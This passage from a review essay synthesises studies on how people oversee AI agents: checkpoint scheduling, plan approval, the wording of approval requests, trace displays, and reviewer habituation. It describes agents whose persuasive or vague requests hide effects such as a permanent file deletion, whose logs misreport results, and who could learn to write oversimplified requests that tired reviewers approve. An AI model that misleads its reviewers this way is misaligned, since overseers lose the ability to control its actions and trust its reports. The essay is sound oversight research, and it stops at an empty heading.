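A standing rule groups actions by kind. Another way to batch them is to let the agent complete several steps before a person reviews the result. The actions have already happened by this checkpoint, so the reviewer decides whether the work so far is right and whether the agent should build on it.

Zhou and colleagues, in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants mostly checked only after the agent had finished, and seven of the eight disliked this. But they didn't want to watch every step either, and one said they would rather do the job themselves.

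When a result was wrong, participants usually went through a cycle of checking whether the final screen matched what they wanted, going back through the steps from the beginning to find the error, correcting the agent with a new instruction, and waiting for it to redo the work from the faulty step onwards. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. In one case, the activity list recorded a click on July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th. In five of the 40 trials, participants missed an error. Sometimes they noticed that something looked odd but assumed the agent would fix it later.

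### How the model places checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a scheduling problem. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) × *B*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *B*(*m* − 1)]

Here *B*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, and the sum runs over every step *m* where the first error could be. If there was no error, the user spends only the time needed to confirm, and the agent moves on. If the first error was at step *m*, the user inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m* to find it and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The schedule then resumes from the last good step.

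The probabilities come from the agent's accuracy. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance of no error between the two checks is *p* raised to the power *j* − *i*. The method also allows accuracy to vary from step to step. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards, choosing the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point. In a simulation with a cluster of unreliable steps in the middle of a task, the method put more checkpoints there.

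This depends on strong assumptions: the task has a clear right and wrong result, an early mistake spoils everything after it, the user always recognises a mistake at a checkpoint, and time is the only drawback considered.

### What it costs to find an error late

For image editing, Zhou and colleagues used figures of 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect one step and 10 seconds to redo one step. If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 16-step task and the user checks after step 4, finding the mistake takes 6 seconds and redoing steps 2 to 4 takes 30, for a total of 36 seconds, not counting confirmation. If the user checks only after step 16, finding the mistake still takes 6 seconds, but the agent has to redo 15 steps, so the total is 156 seconds. Each extra step before the check adds 10 seconds.

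A long run is also more likely to contain a mistake. At 91% accuracy per step, the chance of at least one error is 31% over four steps, 53% over eight and 78% over sixteen. The table below combines the two effects into the average time added to the whole task. This average counts only the first error between checks and excludes the time needed to explain the correction, which is assumed to work.

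| Check after every | Confirming | Finding errors | Redoing steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 160 s | 4 s | 14 s | 179 s |
| 4 steps | 40 s | 9 s | 33 s | 82 s |
| 8 steps | 20 s | 13 s | 53 s | 86 s |
| 16 steps | 10 s | 15 s | 81 s | 107 s |

Small differences in the totals are due to rounding. Checking every step is by far the slowest, and checking once at the end is slower than checking a few times along the way. The difference between four steps and eight is small, so the exact position of a checkpoint may not matter much in a task like this.

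The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In the paper's simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only one at the end when it was 99%. Saving time therefore becomes a weaker reason to interrupt an agent as it gets more reliable. Rare but serious mistakes could still justify interrupting it, but the formula leaves them out because it counts only seconds.

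### Intermediate checks against one check at the end

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent. It filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game *Overcooked* in 16. Each participant supervised every task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted the same kind of error at the same point in both versions. Participants also did one trial with no error, so that they couldn't assume every trial had one.

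Intermediate checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. Time fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

Checkpoints helped most when the error came early, cutting the total time by about 29%. They saved about 2% when the error was in the middle, and made the task 4.5% slower when it was near the end, because the user had spent time confirming several correct stretches. This fits the worked example and suggests that an agent allowed only one extra check should use it early. An early check would also catch a misunderstanding of the request before the agent had built much on it.

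Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checkpoints, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work. But some participants expected fewer checks on tasks that seemed simple, such as shopping, even though real agents often failed at them. If checks are scheduled by actual error rates, users may therefore find them excessive on these tasks, where they are useful.

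The agent's own running time made up 78% of the average trial, and people in the study had to wait while it worked. The time saving may matter less to someone who does something else in the meantime, since they might care more about their own attention than about when the task finishes. In the worked example, the person spends 49 seconds confirming and finding errors when checking every four steps, compared with 25 seconds when checking once at the end. The checkpoints shorten the job because the agent repeats less work, but they interrupt the person more often. If the person is away when a checkpoint arrives, the agent also has to wait, which could easily cancel out the 36 seconds saved.

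It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the scheduling method. Participants did not try a simpler alternative, such as one check halfway through, so the experiment shows only that some intermediate checks were better than none. Although 81% of participants thought that checkpoints reduced errors, the experiment measured the time taken to complete and repair the task, and a design can save time without catching more harmful actions.

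### Approving a plan, or a list all at once

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied the approval of plans, which neither main experiment covers. It had 248 participants and used six simulated everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

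Editing the plan did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. In the three high-risk tasks, every initial plan had some flaw, and many participants trusted it anyway. When the plan was already right, their edits tended to make it worse. Editing helped in one task, where the plan had combined two payments into one step. The agent always missed one of the payments when the plan wasn't edited, but succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases when it was.

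Approving a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent ran automatically, it succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, whether or not users could edit the plan first. Letting users step in during the run raised the rate to 22% or 23%, which is still poor.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result for plans in a study of 48 people using live websites. Plan-based oversight was associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but participants were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. The two studies are compatible if reviewing a plan sometimes keeps the agent from attempting a bad step but gives little help with one that appears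 later. If so, plan approval would work best alongside a check during the run.

An experiment on writing advice suggests that splitting an approval into separate decisions isn't enough to stop people from accepting everything. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. When students had a single choice between all, none and some, 32% accepted everything. When others had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, 31% did. A third group also had to write a short reason for each decision, and only 16% of them accepted all eight. This group accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions than students who made separate decisions without giving reasons (41% against 65%), and about as many of the sound ones.

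Accepting advice on a class exercise differs from letting an agent spend money, and a software fault left that figure as the only one for the all-at-once group. But the result resembles Yan's in that people can make many separate decisions without examining any of them closely, so the number of decisions is a poor guide to how much they checked.

### What to batch, and what remains untested

Yan's results suggest that the "ask" category is the weakest part of batching by rule. "Never" rules worked whenever people chose them, with only a modest downside. Across all 35 participants, they blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. People might use "never" more often if the categories were narrower. For example, a rule against buying optional extras would have stopped the lounge pass and the insurance without affecting the ride to the airport. It is unclear whether people would take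 the trouble to write such rules, or foresee which ones they need.

Batching by run of steps is suitable only when the agent can redo the work. The formula treats a mistake as a delay, which is reasonable for a shopping cart before checkout or an image with a saved original, but not for a sent email or a permanently deleted file, because the agent can't undo either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. These checks have to come before the action, so a tool that works unsupervised for long stretches still needs ordinary approval requests for a few of its steps.

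Neither experiment followed people beyond a single session. Over months, the standing rules might look better, because users would write them once, face fewer requests each day, and tighten a rule after a bad surprise. They might also look worse, because repeated "ask" requests could cause approval fatigue, as Yan notes, and an old "allow" rule may cover a new tool that the user never considered. Checkpoints could also cause fatigue if the first thirty turn up nothing wrong.

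The participants also had nothing of their own at risk. A field study could use people's real accounts and plant actions that go beyond their requests, as long as the software never carried those actions out. It would have to record why people approved actions as well as how often, since a user may have wanted a call to the airport without requesting it.

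## Experiments on what the approval request tells the reviewer

The requests in Yan's experiment were plain and specific. People who review real agents often get less detail, and sometimes the missing detail would have changed their answer.

### Two requests to delete the same files

In an invented example, an agent wants to clear old drafts out of a folder that two colleagues share. It could ask, "May I tidy the project folder?" Or the reviewer could see this:

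> Permanently delete 214 files in /shared/harbour/drafts. You own 171 and Dana Lee owns 43. No backup exists.

| What the reviewer needs to know | "May I tidy the project folder?" | The detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Moving, renaming or deleting | Permanent deletion |
| To how many files? | Unknown | 214 |
| Where? | Somewhere in the project | The drafts folder |
| Whose files are they? | Unknown | 171 are the reviewer's and 43 are Dana's |
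| Can anyone undo it? | Unknown | No |

A reviewer who approves the vague request has probably pictured something harmless, such as sorting files into subfolders. The agent then treats that approval as permission to delete files. Given the detailed request, the reviewer might check with Dana first or tell the agent to archive the files instead.

A request can be even longer than the detailed one and still be vague. Suppose the agent writes: "I've reviewed the project folder carefully and found a number of outdated drafts that no longer serve a purpose. Removing them will make the folder easier to navigate and reduce the risk of someone using an old version. May I go ahead?" This request is 42 words long, more than twice the length of the detailed one, but it leaves out the number of files, their owners and the lack of a backup. Most of the extra words argue for the deletion. If the request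 listed all 214 file names, the reviewer could easily miss the line about the backup.

Even with the detailed request, the reviewer can't tell whether Dana still needs her drafts. The request is also useful only if its numbers are right, which depends on where they come from.

### Text built from the action

If the agent writes the request, the reviewer approves the agent's account of what it is about to do. The agent may have miscounted the files or never checked who owns them. It is safer for an ordinary program to build the text from the proposed action. For a deletion, the program would find and count the files the command matches, look up their owners, check for a backup and put the results into a fixed template. The agent's explanation can still appear below, labeled as the agent's.

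This works only when the program can determine the effects in advance. It can list the files that a simple deletion command would remove, but it usually can't predict everything a script will do. For the `npm test` command discussed earlier, an accurate request might read "Runs a script that the agent edited two minutes ago; effects unknown". That is less reassuring than "Run the test suite", but it gives the reviewer a reason to open the script. People have approved real commands whose wording hid their effects.

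*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that 15 language models acting as reviewers refused 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description of the action and 98% when they read text built from the action itself. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no reviewer can object to a detail that the description omits. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from none to 16%. In most of these refusals, the models were reacting to placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages and files. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

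No people took part, so the figures don't show how much human reviewers would improve. People may skim a request that a model reads in full. But the placeholder problem could well affect people too, because a fuller request contains more harmless details that look odd.

### An approval tied to an amount and a payee

European payment law already requires something similar. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), when a bank has to authenticate a customer for an online payment, it must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that approves the payment must be specific to both, works only once, and becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents, arguing that the action that runs should be exactly the one approved.

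In the invented example, Dana might save another draft in the folder while the reviewer is reading the request. An approval to "delete the drafts folder" would then cover 215 files. An approval tied to the list would cover only the original 214, and the program would have to ask again before deleting the new one. The program should also run the stored command that the reviewer approved rather than a new copy from the agent.

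The payment rule also covers batches, in which one approval releases many payments. The code must then be specific to the total amount and the payees. Since a batch can be very large, someone asked the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, whether the payer has to be made aware of every payee. According to its answer, *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer should be able to check the list if they wish, and the bank must link the code to every payee on it.

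This would be a sensible way to handle the 214 files. The request would show the totals, the owners and the lack of a backup, and link to the full list. The approval would cover only the files on that list. A reviewer who never opens the list could still approve a deletion they would have refused had they read it, but nobody could add files to it after the approval.

The regulation also allows banks to skip authentication in several cases:

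- The payee is on the customer's list of trusted payees. Adding someone to the list needs authentication.
- The payment repeats an earlier one, with the same amount and the same payee.
- The money moves between the customer's own accounts at the same bank.
- The payment is €30 or less, and since the last authentication the customer has spent no more than €100 this way or made no more than five such payments.

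These exemptions work like standing rules, but they are much narrower than Yan's "spending money" category. The small-payment exemption also limits the running total, so many small payments can't add up to a large one without a check. Few of the standing rules described so far have a similar limit. A rule that lets an agent delete temporary files, for instance, could require a new request after the first hundred files.

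Another exemption lets payments skip review if the bank's monitoring rates them as low-risk, as long as the bank's fraud rate for that type of payment stays at or below a set level. Auditors have to check the monitoring method and the reported fraud rates. An agent maker following this example would have to measure the harm done by actions nobody reviewed.

The analogy is weaker for actions with many important details. Two facts identify most payments well enough, but an email has recipients, attachments and a message, any of which could be wrong. The designer of a request to approve an email therefore has to decide which details come first.

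### Rules for displaying and answering requests

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes rules for such choices. A harness is the program around a model that carries out the model's actions and enforces permissions. Joshi built one, called Crewroom, and tried ten others.

Under one rule, the harness's own reason for asking appears before anything the agent wrote. In the folder example, "permanent deletion, no backup" would appear above the agent's remark about tidying up. Otherwise the first thing the reviewer reads about a dangerous command can be the agent's calm explanation.

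Each answer must also match one particular request. Suppose a reviewer on their phone is about to allow a harmless web search when a deletion request replaces it on the screen. If the harness applies the answer to whichever request is current, the tap approves the deletion. If each request has its own identifier, the harness can apply the answer to the search alone, and it can reject answers to requests that are unknown or already closed. When the user stops the agent, the harness should withdraw any open request so that a late approval has no effect.

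Joshi also recommends the following:

- A single tap should be enough only for requests without a warning, and a notification on a locked phone should allow the user to deny but not to approve.
- The harness should make invisible characters visible and scroll a long command to its end, because either could disguise what the command does.
- Before saving an "always allow" answer, the harness should show what the answer covers. On a phone, where that text may not fit, it should count as permission for one action only.
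- A refusal should tell the agent who or what refused and that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" invites the agent to try another way.

Under these rules, warnings take up space and approving from a phone takes longer. Joshi also wants the harness never to answer for the user, so a request sent at midnight could leave the agent idle until morning. Of five other harnesses whose behavior Joshi could determine, four wait indefinitely for an answer.

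Joshi tested whether the software followed the rules but did not test whether people made better decisions. The rule that each answer must match its request hardly needs a study, since nobody benefits when an approval goes to the wrong request. Only tests with people can show whether a warning at the top makes them refuse more bad actions or whether they soon learn to skip it.

### Do people find errors in a record of the agent's steps?

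Along with the request, many products show reviewers a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, often with its reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether traces help reviewers, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Participants mostly judged finished work rather than actions awaiting approval, but both tasks require the reviewer to spot what is wrong.

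In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting a set of recipes in five of ten, and comparing aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

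The participants found the traces long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

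Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process can still fail at one step, such as a search with the wrong date, and a flowchart tends to hide that kind of mistake.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each checklist item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

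### Evidence that reviewers can click on

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is meant to make checking an agent's work depend less on reading. It picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them live, with the same searches and filters applied and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in nearby Highland Park. The reviewer can see the wrong city in the search box and correct it there, without repeating the rest of the search.

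The idea came partly from an analysis of 96 recorded agent runs. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only a quarter of those steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest included loading home pages, closing off dead ends and retrying failed clicks.

Fourteen people then checked eight finished tasks each, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary answer and source links. They could open a list of the agent's steps in both cases. Again, half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to reject these and find the right ones.

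| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: ordinary trace | Linked checklist | Zhang and colleagues: answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all tasks | 73% | 77% | 75% | 82% |
| Correct decisions when the agent was wrong | 54% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Average time per task | 233 s | 221 s | 168 s (correct decisions only) | 130 s (correct decisions only) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

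### Accuracy, time and confidence

Accuracy barely changed in either experiment. The linked checklist produced 37 correct decisions out of 48, compared with 35 for the ordinary trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a miss rate of 46%. The difference came from two right answers that participants rejected with the ordinary trace. HANSEL users corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers, compared with 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A modest improvement could also go undetected in studies this small.

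Participants who reached the right answer did take 22% less time with HANSEL, and they reported less effort. In half of these cases they never had to leave the interface, compared with 2 of 42 cases without HANSEL. The clearest saving with the linked checklist was among people who correctly spotted an error. Their average time fell from 271 to 230 seconds, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the checklist may have had no effect.

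Making checking easier might eventually improve decisions as well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. HANSEL made checking quicker, but its users still missed nearly a third of the wrong answers.

The confidence results are more worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure is presumably less likely to look again or ask a colleague. Among participants who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the linked checklist. Participants who caught an error with the checklist were less confident than those who missed one, averaging 4.23. With HANSEL, confidence rose by more than a point, and some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

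The checklist's design may explain part of this. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark. A request written by the agent has the same weakness, but the checklist is more convincing. HANSEL's pages are closer to the original evidence, but a language model selects them. In tests, the model found 86% of the relevant pages, and a reviewer can't tell from the selected pages whether any are missing.

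Both experiments gave reviewers favorable conditions. Participants knew they were there to check answers, half of the answers contained an error, and they had about five minutes for each. In practice, a person whose agent is waiting for approval may spend ten seconds on a request, and errors are usually rarer. Displays like these therefore seem better suited to a few important decisions, or to a checkpoint after a run of steps, than to every command.

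### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

The studies so far tested people on ordinary websites, but *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pages designed to steer visitors into choices they might not want, with tricks such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, with its written plan in one panel and its screen in another. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement.

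People avoided an average of 85% of the manipulations across the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent, compared with 72% when they worked alone. With the agent, they did better on ten tasks, worse on two and equally well on four. But they reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Many had skipped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed.

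The agent's own behavior also accounts for some of the success. In an earlier test on its own, Operator had avoided the manipulation in 11 of the tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. On those 11 tasks, people overseeing it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90% for people working without the agent. On the other five, they succeeded only 54% of the time, compared with 33% without the agent. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for single tasks are very rough.

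The display also led several participants to examine only the product the agent had chosen and miss the alternatives. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight said they switched back and forth between the plan and the screen, often missing actions as a result. One participant suggested that the agent present its top three options and let the user decide.

This shows a limit of building the request's text from the action. A request to buy a $30 pack of trash bags could give the correct product, price and seller, and the reviewer would still not know about the $12 pack further down the page. When the agent is choosing among products, the alternatives may matter more than an exact description of the purchase. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted to know what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find, neither of which appears in the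 action.

### Making the reviewer stop and think

Adding more information may not help if people don't examine what they already have. Some researchers therefore propose deliberately slowing the reviewer down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of agents weakens the attention and skill needed for good oversight. Among other measures, they suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation or, at high-stakes moments, answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

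The reviewer might have to explain why the 214 files are safe to delete. A reviewer who starts to type an answer may realize they don't know whether Dana kept copies. A yes button doesn't prompt that thought, even when the request mentions her 43 files.

Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument but do not test these designs. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and the agents learn to write confident, oversimplified requests. This risk is plausible, and it is another reason not to let the agent write the whole request.

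The most encouraging evidence comes from the writing experiment described earlier. Tao and colleagues found that students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions but no fewer sound ones, so the requirement seems to have made them more selective rather than just more likely to reject suggestions. The flaws included made-up references and an irrelevant data source, which a careful student had some chance of recognizing.

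The type of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both kinds of question may not have helped, and may even have done harm.

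Yet participants rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two designs by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one. The sense of control in Yan's study was a similarly poor guide to what worked.

Slowing people down doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, and they may be the reviewers who most need help. It is uncertain which of these results would apply to approving an agent's actions, because none of the experiments tested that.

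### The price of a written reason

Suppose writing a reason takes 30 seconds. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 200 actions and sends 20 of them to a reviewer, the reasons would add ten minutes to about three minutes of reading. Writing a reason for all 200 actions would add 100 minutes. Tao and colleagues mention that some instructors in Australia require students to write 50 to 75 words for each AI output they use or reject, which would take one to two minutes to type at 40 words a minute.

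The rule for when to ask, from the section on mathematical models, can be used to estimate roughly when a written reason is worthwhile. Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying ten hours of work, and assume that a written reason raises the reviewer's chance of catching the mistake by 24 percentage points, as it did for the students' flawed suggestions. The reason then saves 86 seconds of rework on average, which is more than the 30 seconds it takes. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, the reason saves only about nine seconds and isn't worth writing. The two times are equal at a risk of roughly 1 in 290. The 24 points may not apply to deletions at all, but the calculation suggests reserving written reasons for unusually risky actions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

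A more serious objection is that giving reasons can become routine too. Someone who approves without reading can also type "looks fine" without thinking. Many of the students' reasons were superficial even within a single class session, yet requiring them still reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions. Perhaps the pause helped, or the knowledge that someone might read the answer, but the experiment could not separate these explanations. It also did not test whether the effect lasts when reviewers have to write dozens of reasons on a busy day.

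To detect this kind of decline, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend more time on complicated actions than on simple ones, or planting errors to see who catches them. They admit that records of these checks are also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff. Reviewers who know the software is timing them can also wait before they click.

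Users of a personal agent can avoid approval requests more easily, because they can turn them off. Joshi noticed, though only once, that a stream of harmless requests pushed people towards a more permissive mode, and requiring written reasons would probably push them harder. A fair trial of forced reflection would have to run for months and count both the people who switched to automatic approval and the mistakes caught by those who didn't.

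## Records of how people review agents' work in practice

The 93% acceptance rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate is for Claude Code users doing their own work, whereas participants in the experiments had little at stake.

### Three reviewers who accept 93%

Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests are harmless and the reviewer ought to refuse the other 50. A perfect reviewer approves 950, or 95%, so a 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Three very different reviewers could each approve 930 requests:

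| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is slightly too cautious | 930 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Refuses 7% at random without reading | about 883 of 950 | about 47 of 50 | 93% |
| Refuses only harmless requests that look alarming | 880 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 100% |

Nobody knows the real share of harmful requests, but it may well be below 5%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox, and an automated reviewer approved 713 (99%). If that reviewer was roughly right and Claude Code's requests are similar, its users, who accept 93% of them, refuse more often than danger alone can explain. They probably refuse many requests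 because they want the agent to do the task another way.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a still higher acceptance rate, 97%, and that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents. Users are clearly able to say no, but they often reject a plan because they want a different one, so the contrast is weak evidence of whether they notice danger. The rise from 93% to 97% could come from users paying less attention, agents behaving better or a different mix of users.

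### Telling care from reflex

Comparing approval times with reading times would help show whether people read the requests. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word request takes ten seconds to read, so someone who approves it after one second has almost certainly not read it. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that someone did read it, because they may have been doing something else. People who speed up also don't always miss more, as the English mammography study found.

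A more direct method is to plant requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

This is much better evidence of inattention than any acceptance rate. The 86% miss rate is about twice the share of Yan's participants who approved every action. However, Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while these testers had to spot a bad command in a project that wasn't theirs. Developers might look harder if their own database were at risk. The company also published the test to support making automated review the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

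The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer in Turan's model also tires, but starts out catching every harmful action. If the testers' figures held in ordinary work, a tired reviewer who saw every action would let through 95% of the harmful ones. If a filter failed to show the reviewer a quarter of the harmful actions but kept the reviewer fresh, 87% would get through. Sending fewer requests would therefore help a little, but even fresh reviewers would approve most of the harmful actions they saw. Some of the decline may also have arisen because people who approve without reading get through more requests, so they would make up a larger share of the testers who reached 50.

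Later outcomes are the third kind of evidence, and they are hard to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. This figure doesn't measure how often reviewers miss harmful actions, because the sample leaves out every session that raised no flag, and some of the harmful actions may have run under a standing rule, without anyone seeing a request.

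### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Code review records cover the same people over longer periods, because reviewers make decisions repeatedly and each decision is dated. When a developer or an agent proposes a change to a project, another person can approve it, request changes or just comment. This differs from answering an approval request because the reviewer judges finished work and can take hours over it.

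Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Both rates are far below 93%, partly because many reviews are only comments. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

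Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise of 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last, but the paired figure is more reliable. Much of the difference between the two figures arises because the paired one compares halves rather than tenths. On a steady climb, the gap between halves is only five-ninths of the gap between the first and last tenths, which would reduce 14.5 points to about 8. The rest may arise because the researchers pooled everyone's reviews and ordered them by each reviewer's running count. The last tenth may therefore come mainly from the busiest reviewers, who may have been more approving all along.

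Across the same tenths, inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. They also declined in a paired comparison of early and late reviews. The median time between opening a change and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

### Habituation, trust or workload

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern best. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with steady approval rates wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting just as closely.

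But fewer comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers looked less carefully. If agents had started to write better code, an attentive reviewer would also have approved more of it and commented less. All four of the main agents received updates in 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. The changes did not get smaller, so size does not explain the drop in comments, but a change of the same size can contain fewer faults.

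The researchers also compared agent-written changes with human-written ones in the same projects, looking at 728 people who had reviewed both. In January, these reviewers approved 31% of the agents' changes and 38% of the human ones. By June, their approval rate for human changes had fallen to 29%, so they hadn't become lenient about everything, but their rate for agents' changes was about 10 percentage points higher than that. They could have grown used to agents, or the agents could have improved. The human-written changes may also have become harder to approve if developers had begun to hand the easy work to agents.

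The longer wait suggests a heavier workload. A change that sits unopened for 13 hours and then takes a minute to approve counts as a 13-hour wait, so the wait does not measure reading time. A growing backlog could lengthen waits and reduce comments even if reviewers were as alert as ever.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied open-source projects from 224 organizations and found more support for this explanation. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for changes without it. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use throughout. Habituation to agents can't easily explain shorter reviews of human code, although some of the code counted as human was surely written by AI that left no trace.

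Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its old level. If a team's total output grew that much and the number of comments on it stayed the same, comments per line would fall to 35% of the old level. The actual fall was close to this, although the median contributor's growth is only a rough guide to growth in the total.

Yu's data leave out changes that never get a review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with an AI closed without explicit review.

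These records show people writing less about each change, probably in large part because the number of changes is growing. They can't show whether reviewers miss more faults, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find.

### A company that doubled its output

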